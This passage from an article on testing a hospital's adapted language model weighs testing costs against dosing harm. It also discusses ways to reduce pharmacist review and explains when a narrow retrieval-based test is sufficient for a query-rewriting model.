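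But a wrong dose does the same harm whether the model cost $100 or $10 million to train, so it is fairer to compare the $4,000 cost of testing with the harm that testing could prevent over 10,000 questions a year. If the hospital can't afford that much testing, it has a good reason to use the starting model with retrieval instead. It would still have to test the doses, but it wouldn't have to look for damage from its own training.

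The hospital can also reduce the pharmacists' work. When comparing the models, they can skip any question on which both give the same drug, dose and advice, because those answers can't favour either model. They still need to mark a random sample of all the answers to estimate how often the adapted model is wrong. Duke limits its full review to prompts it wants to offer to everyone. By August 2026, staff had saved 752 prompts, but only two had completed that review.

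A narrow test is enough when the model has a narrow job and its mistakes are easy to catch. In *Read the Docs Before Rewriting* (2025), the adapted model only rewrites users' questions for search. Continued pretraining raised the accuracy of the final answers from 42.8% to 48.9% on one dataset, and scores by 1.3 points on two others. If the hospital used its model this way, staff would never read the model's own words, and a program could cut off any query that ran too long. The developers could take a few hundred real questions and count how often the right guideline page appears in the search results with the adapted model and with the starting model. They wouldn't need to test the adapted model's bedside advice unless it was later used to write the answers too.
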